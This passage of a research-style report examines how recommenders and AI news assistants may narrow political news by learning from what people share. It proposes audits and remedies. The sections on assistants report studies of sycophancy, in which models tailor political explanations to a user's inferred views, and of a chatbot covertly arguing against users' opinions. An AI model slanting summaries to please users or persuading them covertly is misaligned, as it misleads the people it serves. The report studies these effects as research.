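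If this is right, ranking by shares would show people more of what they agree with, while ranking by replies would show them more of what they object to. A platform that stopped using shares but kept its weight on replies might show people more from the other side, but much of it could make them angry.

The evidence for this is thin. The results for each action come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and less than 7% of those actions were replies. The values in the study aren't the same as political sides, since a Democrat and a Republican can both care about tradition. The researchers only observed what people did and didn't change the weights, so they couldn't show that replies caused the mismatch.

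No published study of a deployed recommender has changed the weight of shares alone and measured how politically mixed people's feeds became. Facebook came close when it removed its downstream prediction for civic and health posts, but the planning document reports the effect on misinformation, not on how politically mixed feeds became. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's feeds in 2020 without changing what the ranking learned from shares. Levy found that Facebook gave newly followed opposing outlets less space in early 2018, just after it introduced the points system, but the ranking could have been responding to clicks, comments or other behaviour.

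The size of the effect on real platforms is therefore unknown, and its direction may vary. The changes Gauthier and colleagues found on X can't be attributed to selective sharing. Democrats' slightly more mixed feeds don't show that selective sharing is harmless, because it could have narrowed those feeds while replies or a general tilt towards conservative posts widened them by more.

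## AI assistants that choose and summarise news

An *AI assistant* is a system built on a language model that finds, selects or summarises news for one user. A feed offers a long list of posts, while an assistant usually gives a few stories or a single answer. Selective sharing could narrow this selection if the assistant learns from what people share, or if it shares things on their behalf. An assistant could also narrow someone's news for reasons unrelated to sharing, such as how they word their questions.

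### Who gets news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, found that 10% of people worldwide used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called it their main source. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported that use was not rising in Britain or the United States, and most of the evidence on selective sharing comes from the United States.

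Use was higher among people who were very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%). The Reuters Institute puts this down partly to their greater interest in news. Marie and colleagues found that people with extreme views also had a stronger preference for sharing stories that matched their views. If assistants learn from shares, some of their keenest users may therefore supply the most one-sided examples.

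Many people ask chatbots about stories they already know about. Among users in 45 markets, 42% asked follow-up questions, 34% asked for summaries and 33% asked whether a source was reliable. About 35% used a chatbot to get the latest news, the use that most clearly lets the chatbot choose the stories.

Across 27 markets, 9% of survey respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. A little under half of users therefore say they regularly click through, though the true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate such habits. The rest often read only the assistant's summary. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets the 4% beside a figure for active users, which makes it look as if 96% of users rarely check.

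### What the companies say their assistants learn from

Since April 2024, users have been able to ask ChatGPT to remember things for later chats. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default version now also draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail.

ChatGPT Pulse, OpenAI's first attempt at a daily briefing, did research overnight and presented the results in the morning as a small set of cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a version for subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI has since decided to retire Pulse and tells users to schedule a daily briefing in ChatGPT instead.

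OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the US in September.

| Assistant | What users tell it directly | What it remembers | Accounts it can draw on |
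|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Corrections to its memory | Past chats and saved details | Gmail, if connected |
| ChatGPT Pulse | Thumbs up or down, and requests for the next day | Past chats and saved details | Gmail and Google Calendar, if switched on |
| Dots | Feedback and edits | ChatGPT's memory, and how the user likes to work | Whichever apps the user connects, from more than 4,000 |
| Muse | Goals, and requests to forget things | Details from conversations | Whichever apps the user connects, and Facebook and Instagram profiles |

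The list of signals on OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* doesn't include shares, but it may be incomplete, because OpenAI introduces it with "including". OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement for dots, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that they learn continuously from feedback and pick up the user's preferences and way of thinking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "learn what matters to you". These descriptions are looser than the Pulse list and could cover the articles someone forwards, but they don't confirm it.

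Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) doesn't mention shares either, but it gives the example of Muse turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Social Media Today reports that Muse connects to people's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. An agent that can read saved posts could probably read reposts too, but Meta doesn't say whether Muse uses them to choose or word anything.

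A company that runs both a feed and an assistant can also use the same records for both. Meta plans to use people's activity with outside businesses, such as shopping, to personalise both feeds and AI replies, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*. Users can switch this off. A company can also use conversations with its assistant in its other products. The linguist Emily Bender complained to Fortune (2025) that Meta had used people's clicks and posts to target ads and was now "mining your conversations with chatbots". Meta says it doesn't pass Muse conversations to its ad systems, but that promise doesn't cover how it ranks posts.

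X has gone furthest in combining the two. The Grok-based model behind its feed learns from what users share, but it ranks posts and doesn't summarise them.

### Shares as ratings

An assistant could learn from shares by treating them as ratings, remembering them, training on them, or drafting and sending them itself. The argument for each of these is based mostly on how the products work, because studies of assistants have measured other things.

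The simplest way for an assistant to learn from what a user forwards would be to count each forwarded item as a thumbs up, as a recommender does. A woman who reads both sides but forwards only one would again seem to dislike the other.

A short briefing is more likely than a long feed to leave out uncongenial news altogether. Suppose two-thirds of the stories an assistant considers suitable for a reader are congenial. A feed of 200 posts drawn at random from those stories would include about 67 uncongenial ones. A daily briefing of five would include one or two on average, and none on about 13% of days. The reader also can't scroll further to find the missing stories.

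However, a briefing produces few shares to learn from. If she sees five stories a day and forwards 2% of them, she shares one every ten days on average. The assistant would have to either give each share a lot of weight or rely on her chats and ratings, which are more plentiful.

An OpenAI representative said that a user's feedback on Pulse would improve only that user's own Pulse, according to techyes' *Openai really really wants you to start your day with chatgpt pulse*. If feedback is used this way, a few heavy sharers can't shape everyone's news, as they can in a recommender that pools people's behaviour. But each person's briefing then depends entirely on her own habits.

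### Shares as memories

When someone shares a story, a recommender usually adjusts numbers that affect how it treats similar stories. An assistant can use the same share to write a sentence about the person, which can then affect its answers on unrelated subjects.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him post an article attacking a Republican tax plan. The assistant might save a note that he opposes Republican economic policy. Months later, when he asks about a budget vote or a candidate for governor, that note could influence which facts the assistant presents first. If he had posted the article to please his friends, the assistant would be relying on a false note about him.

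He has a better chance of spotting the mistake than he would with a feed, because he can read the memory, and he can then correct it. But OpenAI says the summary of what ChatGPT remembers doesn't necessarily include every detail that memory can draw on. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often, but doesn't delete the chat it came from. Axios reports that the "memory sources" shown with an answer also include only some of the context behind it.

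### Shares as training data

Companies also use conversations to train the models that everyone uses. OpenAI trains on Pulse cards that become part of a user's chat history, if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. It doesn't train on the Gmail and Calendar content that Pulse reads. Dots have a training setting too, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Muse users can opt out of having Meta train its models on their interactions.

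If a company treated forwarded answers as good answers, training would push the model towards whatever people most like to forward. If all users shared a single model, this would shift everyone's news in the same direction and wouldn't separate the parties. Törnberg and colleagues got models to diverge only by training separate copies on different audiences.

But a single model could still learn to treat liberals and conservatives differently. During training it might see many cases in which a user who seems conservative from the remembered details forwards the conservative-sounding answer, and as many in which a user who seems liberal forwards the liberal-sounding one. The model would do best on these cases by matching its answers to the user's apparent politics. If it learned to do this, it would tailor its answers even for someone who had never shared anything, as long as its memory contained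 some clue to her politics. Collaborative filtering does something similar, but an assistant could tailor its wording as well as its choice of stories.

### When the assistant does the sharing

An agent that writes or sends posts makes part of the user's choice about what to share. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests having a dot turn an interview transcript into social media posts and apply the user's edits across the drafts. Muse checks with the user before sending an email. In both cases the user still has a say, but she chooses from what the agent has prepared.

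Suppose an agent suggests ten articles for a woman to post, eight congenial and two uncongenial, and she approves half of each kind. Her followers see four congenial articles and one uncongenial one. That ratio comes from the agent's selection, because she approved both kinds at the same rate. If the agent then learned from her posts alone, it would wrongly infer that she prefers congenial articles. It could avoid this by also recording the suggestions she rejected and calculating her approval rate for each kind. This is the same correction as dividing shares by impressions in a feed.

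Agents could also make sharing more one-sided just by making it easier. Many people already share links without opening them, and approving a ready-made post takes even less thought. But an agent can read the whole article before drafting a post, which many people don't do before they share.

There is some direct evidence that talking to an AI changes what people post. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against the theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while those in favour had little effect. People seem to have been more careful about passing on a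 false claim than about believing it. The posts were only for the experiment, and most political news isn't a conspiracy theory. People might be more willing to post a true but one-sided story after hearing it from an AI.

### Balanced sources and a slanted summary

A feed can be one-sided in the articles it shows, but the publisher writes the headline and everyone who sees the article sees the same text. An assistant writes its own summary, and can write it differently for each reader.

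Suppose a city limits rent increases. One newspaper reports that tenants are relieved, and another reports that landlords plan to build fewer homes. An assistant could tell one reader that the limit protects thousands of tenants, though landlords object. It could tell another that the limit may lead to fewer new homes, though tenants welcome it. Each summary is accurate and cites both newspapers, so anyone who checked only the citations would conclude that the two readers had received the same balanced news.

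Counting an assistant's sources could therefore miss differences in how it summarises them, just as counting a feed's outlets misses differences in which of their stories it shows. Whether assistants can slant their summaries to suit a particular reader is a separate question from how often they do. Few readers could notice such slanting, because each sees only one version.

### Whether assistants tailor their answers

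Early research focused on search. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared people who researched a controversial topic using a conversational search system with people who used ordinary web search. The conversational group asked more one-sided questions, and a version of the system that reinforced their existing views made the imbalance worse. This narrowing began with the users' own questions, so it didn't depend on what people shared or on records of their past behaviour. The study came out before OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, so it couldn't show what happens when an assistant has stored information about a user's politics.

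Later research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, has taken up that question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. The models were generally more agreeable with it, and user profiles like those an assistant keeps in memory had the largest effect. The models' explanations of political topics moved towards a user's viewpoint only when the models could accurately work out that viewpoint from the chats.

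This last result suggests how shares could matter even if an assistant never treated them as ratings. Many people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, so their chats may reveal little about their views. A list of the articles they had posted would reveal much more, although it would reflect the side they show in public. The study had only 38 participants, and it tested explanations and advice rather than news selection. An assistant might adjust the tone of an explanation for each person but pick the same news stories for everyone, or vary the stories but not the tone.

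Models also have political leanings apart from any tailoring. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether these leanings affect users' opinions. When researchers told models to argue for a side, the models were at least as persuasive as campaign advertising usually is. In ordinary informational chats, the models had no detectable effect on users' opinions, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A mild slant in a neutral-sounding answer may therefore have little effect on opinions, at least in one conversation.

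### How much a slanted assistant changes opinions

Daily use gives an assistant many more chances to influence someone than a single conversation does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over two months with 3,160 people. One group received a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group received an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

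| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in daily life. The economist Karthik Tadepalli had made a similar point a week earlier in his essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), which contrasts the many studies in which AI out-argues even champion debaters with the lack of evidence that it is changing minds outside those studies.

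The field experiment is the best evidence so far that a hidden slant has small effects, but a news assistant differs from the chatbot in two important ways. The chatbot could address a subject only after the user raised it, whereas a daily briefing selects the subjects and could present the same policy every morning. The chatbot also argued against people's views, while an assistant that learned from selective sharing would mostly support them.

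In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants had personalised conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their stated views. Attempts to weaken them made people less confident for up to 21 days. Attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect, perhaps because people who already hold a view have heard most of the arguments for it. This result counts against the fear that an agreeable assistant will quickly make its users more certain.

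Tailoring the message doesn't seem to add much persuasive power either. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages customised for the recipient were not much more effective than a single generic one. But they tested deliberate attempts to persuade, not an assistant that chooses news using months of memory.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports British experiments in which talking with a model that was trying to persuade people changed their opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of one model's conversations remained. Follow-up questions are the most common way people use chatbots for news, so a slant could have more influence in the answers to those questions than in the summary that started the conversation.

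All of these studies measured opinions, but a narrow briefing could do harm without changing anyone's opinions. Someone whose assistant leaves out most stories that embarrass her party may keep the same views but not know about those stories.

### How an assistant could broaden people's news

People can ask an assistant about a story without their followers seeing the question and wondering which side they are on. A conservative who would never post a *HuffPost* article can ask what it says, and a liberal can ask for the best argument against a policy she supports. If the assistant remembers those questions, it will have a record of interests that don't show up in what they share. For people who read both sides but share only one, an assistant that learns from their chats could therefore offer a more mixed selection of news than one that learns from their shares.

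People can also ask an assistant for balance. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35% of those who used chatbots for news said one reason was to compile stories from different outlets. OpenAI said it wanted Pulse to include topics that were new to a user but close to her interests. Neither the survey nor OpenAI's statement shows that people end up with more news that opposes their views. In Milli and colleagues' experiment with tweets, people's stated preferences favoured their own side, and their requests to an assistant could too.

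Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to arguments against their own position if they thought an AI had written them. They were also more willing to share those arguments and look for more, and they felt less hostile towards the other side. According to Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), participants saw the AI as more objective than a person.

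*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers another explanation. Participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either an AI or another person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they doubted they could change its mind, so they argued back less and were persuaded more as a result.

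If this holds for political news, an assistant could get people to consider, and even pass on, stories that they would reject from a political opponent. That would lower k, the share-rate ratio. The same lack of resistance would leave people less protected against an assistant that slanted its summaries, so the benefit depends on the assistant offering the other side, which an assistant trained to repeat what its users like to share would be unlikely to do.

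## How to test for the effect and reduce it

News services often measure how varied their feeds are, but these measures usually cover only the stories a recommender shows. A test for selective sharing must also cover the stories people pass on, and it needs a lot of data because people share so few of the stories they see.

### What diversity measures count

The simplest measures are the number of outlets in a single list of recommended stories and how widely those stories vary in slant. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes two other common measures: intra-list distance, which is the average difference between pairs of items, and the Gini index, which measures how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations. Researchers often score only the top of the list. *D-RDW* (2025), for example, tests a news recommender on its top 20 items.

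Other measures compare the list with something else. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) proposed five measures based on theories of democracy. Two cover how emotional the articles are and how often they mention people from minority groups. The table shows the other three.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A user's recommendations and her reading history | They have the same mix of topics or styles |
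| Fragmentation | Different users' recommendations | Everyone gets the same news events |
| Representation | The opinions in the recommendations and in all available articles | They have the same mix of opinions |

None of these contains k, the share-rate ratio, because none uses share rates. Representation, for instance, is

Σ p(o) × ln(p(o) / q(o))

where p(o) is the proportion of available articles with opinion o, and q(o) is the proportion in the user's recommendations. Suppose half of the available stories and half of a woman's feed favour each side. Her feed scores 0, an exact match. If her k is 3, however, 75% of the stories she passes on are congenial. The same formula applied to her shares gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.14.

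Calibration uses a similar formula and can be more misleading. If a service treats her shares as her history, a feed that is 75% congenial will score 0, a perfect match. The same feed scores 0.14 when measured against what she reads, which is half from each side. The service would therefore record an improvement when her feed narrowed.

### What an audit would record

A better audit would log every time a political story appeared on a user's screen, how it got there, and whether the user opened or shared it. Each story would need its own slant score, based on its text. If the scores were based on who shared each story, a story would count as conservative partly because conservatives shared it. The test would then be circular, and k would come out too high.

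The auditors could then calculate k for liberals and conservatives, for heavy and light sharers, and for public posts and private messages. They should count shares with hostile comments separately. They would also track which shared stories reached the recipients' screens and compare the slant of those stories with that of the rest of the recipients' feeds.

These records would show how selectively people share, but not whether the recommender narrows feeds as a result. To find out, a platform could train two versions of the same recommender, one with sharing data and one without, and randomly assign users to them. The main outcome would be how much of the political news in each group's feeds was congenial.

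The second version must not use shares at all, so setting their weight in the ranking score to zero isn't enough if the software still uses past shares to predict clicks. Each version should also learn only from its own users. Otherwise, the version without shares could learn from the clicks of people whose feeds had already been narrowed by shares. Assigning friends to the same group would help, because fewer stories would then pass between the groups.

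Auditors should report the amount of political news as well as the mix, since removing shares could reduce both sides' stories equally, leaving the mix unchanged. The test should probably last at least three months, because users take about that long to adjust to a change in ranking, according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

A similar test would work for an AI assistant. Only one of the two groups would have an assistant with access to what users had shared. Auditors would compare the stories each assistant chose and how it worded its summaries of the same events.

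### How much data the audit needs

Suppose a user sees 1,000 stories from each side and shares 1.5% of the congenial ones and 0.5% of the uncongenial ones. That makes 15 shares and five shares, so k is 3. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on these two small numbers. If a is the number of congenial shares and b the number of uncongenial ones, the standard error of ln k is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b) = √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52

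Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95% interval for k of about 1.1 to 8.3, so the user could be almost impartial or extremely selective. The table shows how the interval shrinks with more data.

| Impressions from each side | Congenial and uncongenial shares | 95% interval for k |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 and 5 | 1.1 to 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 150 and 50 | 2.2 to 4.1 |
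| 100,000 | 1,500 and 500 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 and 5,000 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

Few people see enough political news for a reliable individual estimate. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024) recorded what Americans saw on X in the summer of 2024. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, and about a third of the posts participants saw were political. At that rate, a user would need more than two months to see 1,000 political posts from each side, even if every political post took a side and the feed was balanced. Seeing 10,000 from each side would take almost two years, and by then the user's tastes or X's ranking might have changed. The share rates in the example are realistic, since participants reshared between about 0.5% and 1.1% of posts, depending on the group.

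Over a single week, such a user would have a 59% chance of sharing no uncongenial stories, which would make k impossible to calculate. A lower k is also harder to detect. If k were 2 and she shared 20 stories in total, the interval would be about 0.8 to 5.1, which includes 1, the value for no selectivity. A one-sided feed makes the estimate less precise. With 1,600 congenial impressions and 400 uncongenial ones, a k of 3 would produce 24 congenial shares and two uncongenial ones, and an interval of roughly 0.7 to 13.

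Pooling 1,000 users like her would give a million impressions from each side and a precise k for the group. But the heaviest sharers would dominate the result, so auditors should also report an average that gives each person equal weight. The formula also treats every share as independent, although one viral story can produce thousands of related shares. If this cut the effective sample size to a quarter, the interval for 10,000 impressions would widen from 2.2–4.1 to about 1.6–5.7. Auditors can account for related shares by repeating the calculation on random samples of whole users and whole stories.

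Comparing the two recommenders needs fewer people than these numbers suggest, because it measures impressions, which are plentiful. Suppose the congenial share of people's political news has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between the groups, we would need about 1,600 people in each. Assigning friends to the same group would require more people.

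### Who could run the audit

Platforms already have the records and routinely test changes on random groups of users. Outside researchers can seek some of the same data under European Union law. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to civic debate and elections (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was added to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so researchers could also use Article 40 to study an AI assistant.

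The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request. Those that suit this audit well include each user's history of exposure and engagement, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of a platform's own experiments. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on the grounds that the data are commercially sensitive.

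In practice, access has been slow. The application system opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that one team applied for TikTok data that day and was rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the researchers were independent of commercial interests.

By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, no access to non-public data had been approved, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). In July, the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave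 the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Even with an approved application, researchers can ask for the results of experiments a platform has run, but Article 40 doesn't let them order a new one. If no platform has trained a recommender without shares, they can measure k and trace what recipients see, but they can't make the main comparison. The law also concerns risks in the EU, so the results might not apply to the American users in most existing studies.

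Researchers can also use browser extensions. Stray and colleagues used one to record 196 million items that consenting Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, along with 84 million actions such as likes and shares. If researchers scored the political stories for slant, they could use records like these to estimate k for each group of users. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and although it could reorder a feed, it couldn't retrain the platform's recommender.

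### Changing how the software uses shares

The most direct remedy is to reduce or remove the weight given to predicted shares when ranking political stories. In the earlier example with X's August weights, the congenial and uncongenial stories would get the same score without predicted shares.

The drawback is that other signals then count for more. Replies, which often go to posts people object to, would rise from 21% to 29% of the congenial story's score, so the feed could show angrier posts. There is still no field evidence of the effect on political balance, even from Facebook's removal of its reshare prediction for civic posts.

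Correcting for exposure takes less work because platforms already count impressions. But the evidence that it works comes from simulations, and in a one-sided feed the correction has the same sampling problem as the audit.

### Ranking by approval from both sides

*Bridging* means favouring content that people who usually disagree both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Users propose notes and rate each other's, and an algorithm decides which ones to display. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

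rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The software infers fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, from patterns in the ratings. What remains is iₙ, the approval that shared viewpoints can't explain, and X displays notes for which it is high.

Suppose 80 raters on the left and 20 on the right score two notes from 0 to 1. The left gives the first note 0.9 and the right gives it 0.1. Both sides give the second note 0.7. The first note has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.70, because the left has more raters. If the two viewpoints are −1 and 1 and the first two terms are 0, iₙ is 0.5 for the first note and 0.7 for the second, so the second note ranks higher. A recommender could treat shares the same way, favouring stories that both sides pass on.

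Community notes reduce sharing of the posts they correct. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X for which users had proposed notes between March and June 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. That is about 38% fewer reposts per view, so people who saw the post were less willing to pass it on. But notes often arrived late, so total reposts over a post's life fell by only 11.6%. Only 16.9% of the posts received a note.

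Bridging may also change how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that contributors' ratings were less divided by ideology after Community Notes adopted the bridging algorithm. The system also classified more notes as helpful and more as unhelpful. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

Bridging works least well on divisive subjects, which is its main drawback. In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud were published, compared with 12.6% of notes about Ukraine and Russia. A feed that required approval from both sides could similarly favour warnings about fraud over an accurate report that embarrassed one party.

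Evidence from feeds is more limited. In June 2025, X began testing a way to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that the pilot's ratings would not affect a post's reach.

Stray and colleagues tested bridging on real feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. For 1,433 users, their extension replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Polarization, measured by how people felt about the two parties' supporters, did not fall significantly in this group. These users also spent less time on X, which gives a platform a commercial reason to avoid bridging.

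### Moving hostile posts down

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues tried to reduce hostility instead of balancing the two sides. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For one group of users, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for a week. Compared with a control group, these users felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. A separate group saw more flagged posts and became 2.5 degrees colder. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

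Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a drop. The reshare rate was 0.46% for people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% for their control group. This difference of more than a third wasn't statistically significant because reshares were so rare.

Stray and colleagues' larger experiment suggests that the benefit can last. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Two had significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042), and the other added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings (0.044).

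The alternatives together cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. People also reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the extension added news, and their knowledge of the news did not improve.

These results matter only indirectly for selective sharing, because a feed can become more polite without becoming more balanced. Neither experiment was designed to measure k. But people who feel less hostile to the other party may be more willing to pass on its better arguments. Researchers could test this with the same recordings.

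### Prompts, forwarding limits and user controls

Other remedies aim to change sharing itself. In an experiment on Twitter, Pennycook and colleagues sent users private messages asking them to judge the accuracy of one headline, and these users then shared news from slightly more reliable sites. But more accurate sharing can still be one-sided, as it was after the warning in Guriev and colleagues' experiment.

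Prompts to read before sharing could do more to balance what people share if people are most selective with stories they haven't opened. Twitter reported in 2020 that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing such a prompt. The woman in the earlier example had opened only one of the stories she shared from each side. If a prompt stopped her from sharing the rest, her shares would be balanced. If she opened them all and shared them anyway, the prompt would not change what she shared. Prompts also add a step for everyone, including people who have already read the article elsewhere.

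Limits on forwarding shorten the chains in which one-sidedness builds up. In 2020, WhatsApp limited forwarding to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through many people, and reported a 70% fall in such messages. A limit like this doesn't lower k, and it restricts useful news too.

User controls let readers decide whether their feed is personalised. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EU's data protection board (EDPB) says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present this option as prominently as the personalised one and stop profiling users while it is on. Such a feed can't learn from a user's shares, but it can still include what their friends choose to share. Switching to it may also change little for existing users, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment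 on X.

Another type of control would rank posts by what users say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this online by reordering tweets based on people's answers to a questionnaire about their values. In one part of the study, 141 participants compared pairs of feeds and tried to identify which one reflected a particular value. The feeds appeared on a test site rather than a live platform, so the study can't show whether people would keep using such a control or whether their news would become more balanced.

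### Sharing as expression

One objection to all these remedies is that people are entitled to share only their own side. Someone who posts articles supporting a candidate is campaigning and has no duty to give the opponent equal space. Green and colleagues make a similar argument in defence of curation bubbles. This objection is a good reason to be cautious about limits on forwarding, which restrict what people can pass on.

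This argument is weaker against changing what a recommender learns. The woman can post as many articles for her candidate as she likes without the software treating them as a sign that she doesn't want to read about the opponent. If she opens stories from both sides, her clicks are better evidence of what she reads than her posts are. A setting that kept her posts from influencing her own feed would preserve the difference between what she shares and what she reads, and people who wanted their feeds to match their posts could leave it off.

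Her followers' feeds are a harder case, because ranking her posts lower reduces her audience even if she remains free to post. The theories of democracy that Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe lead to different answers. Under a liberal theory, people know what they need, so a follower who wants one-sided news should be able to get it. Under a deliberative theory, the platform should give different opinions equal space. An audit can show how far a recommender is from either goal, but people have to choose between the two goals.
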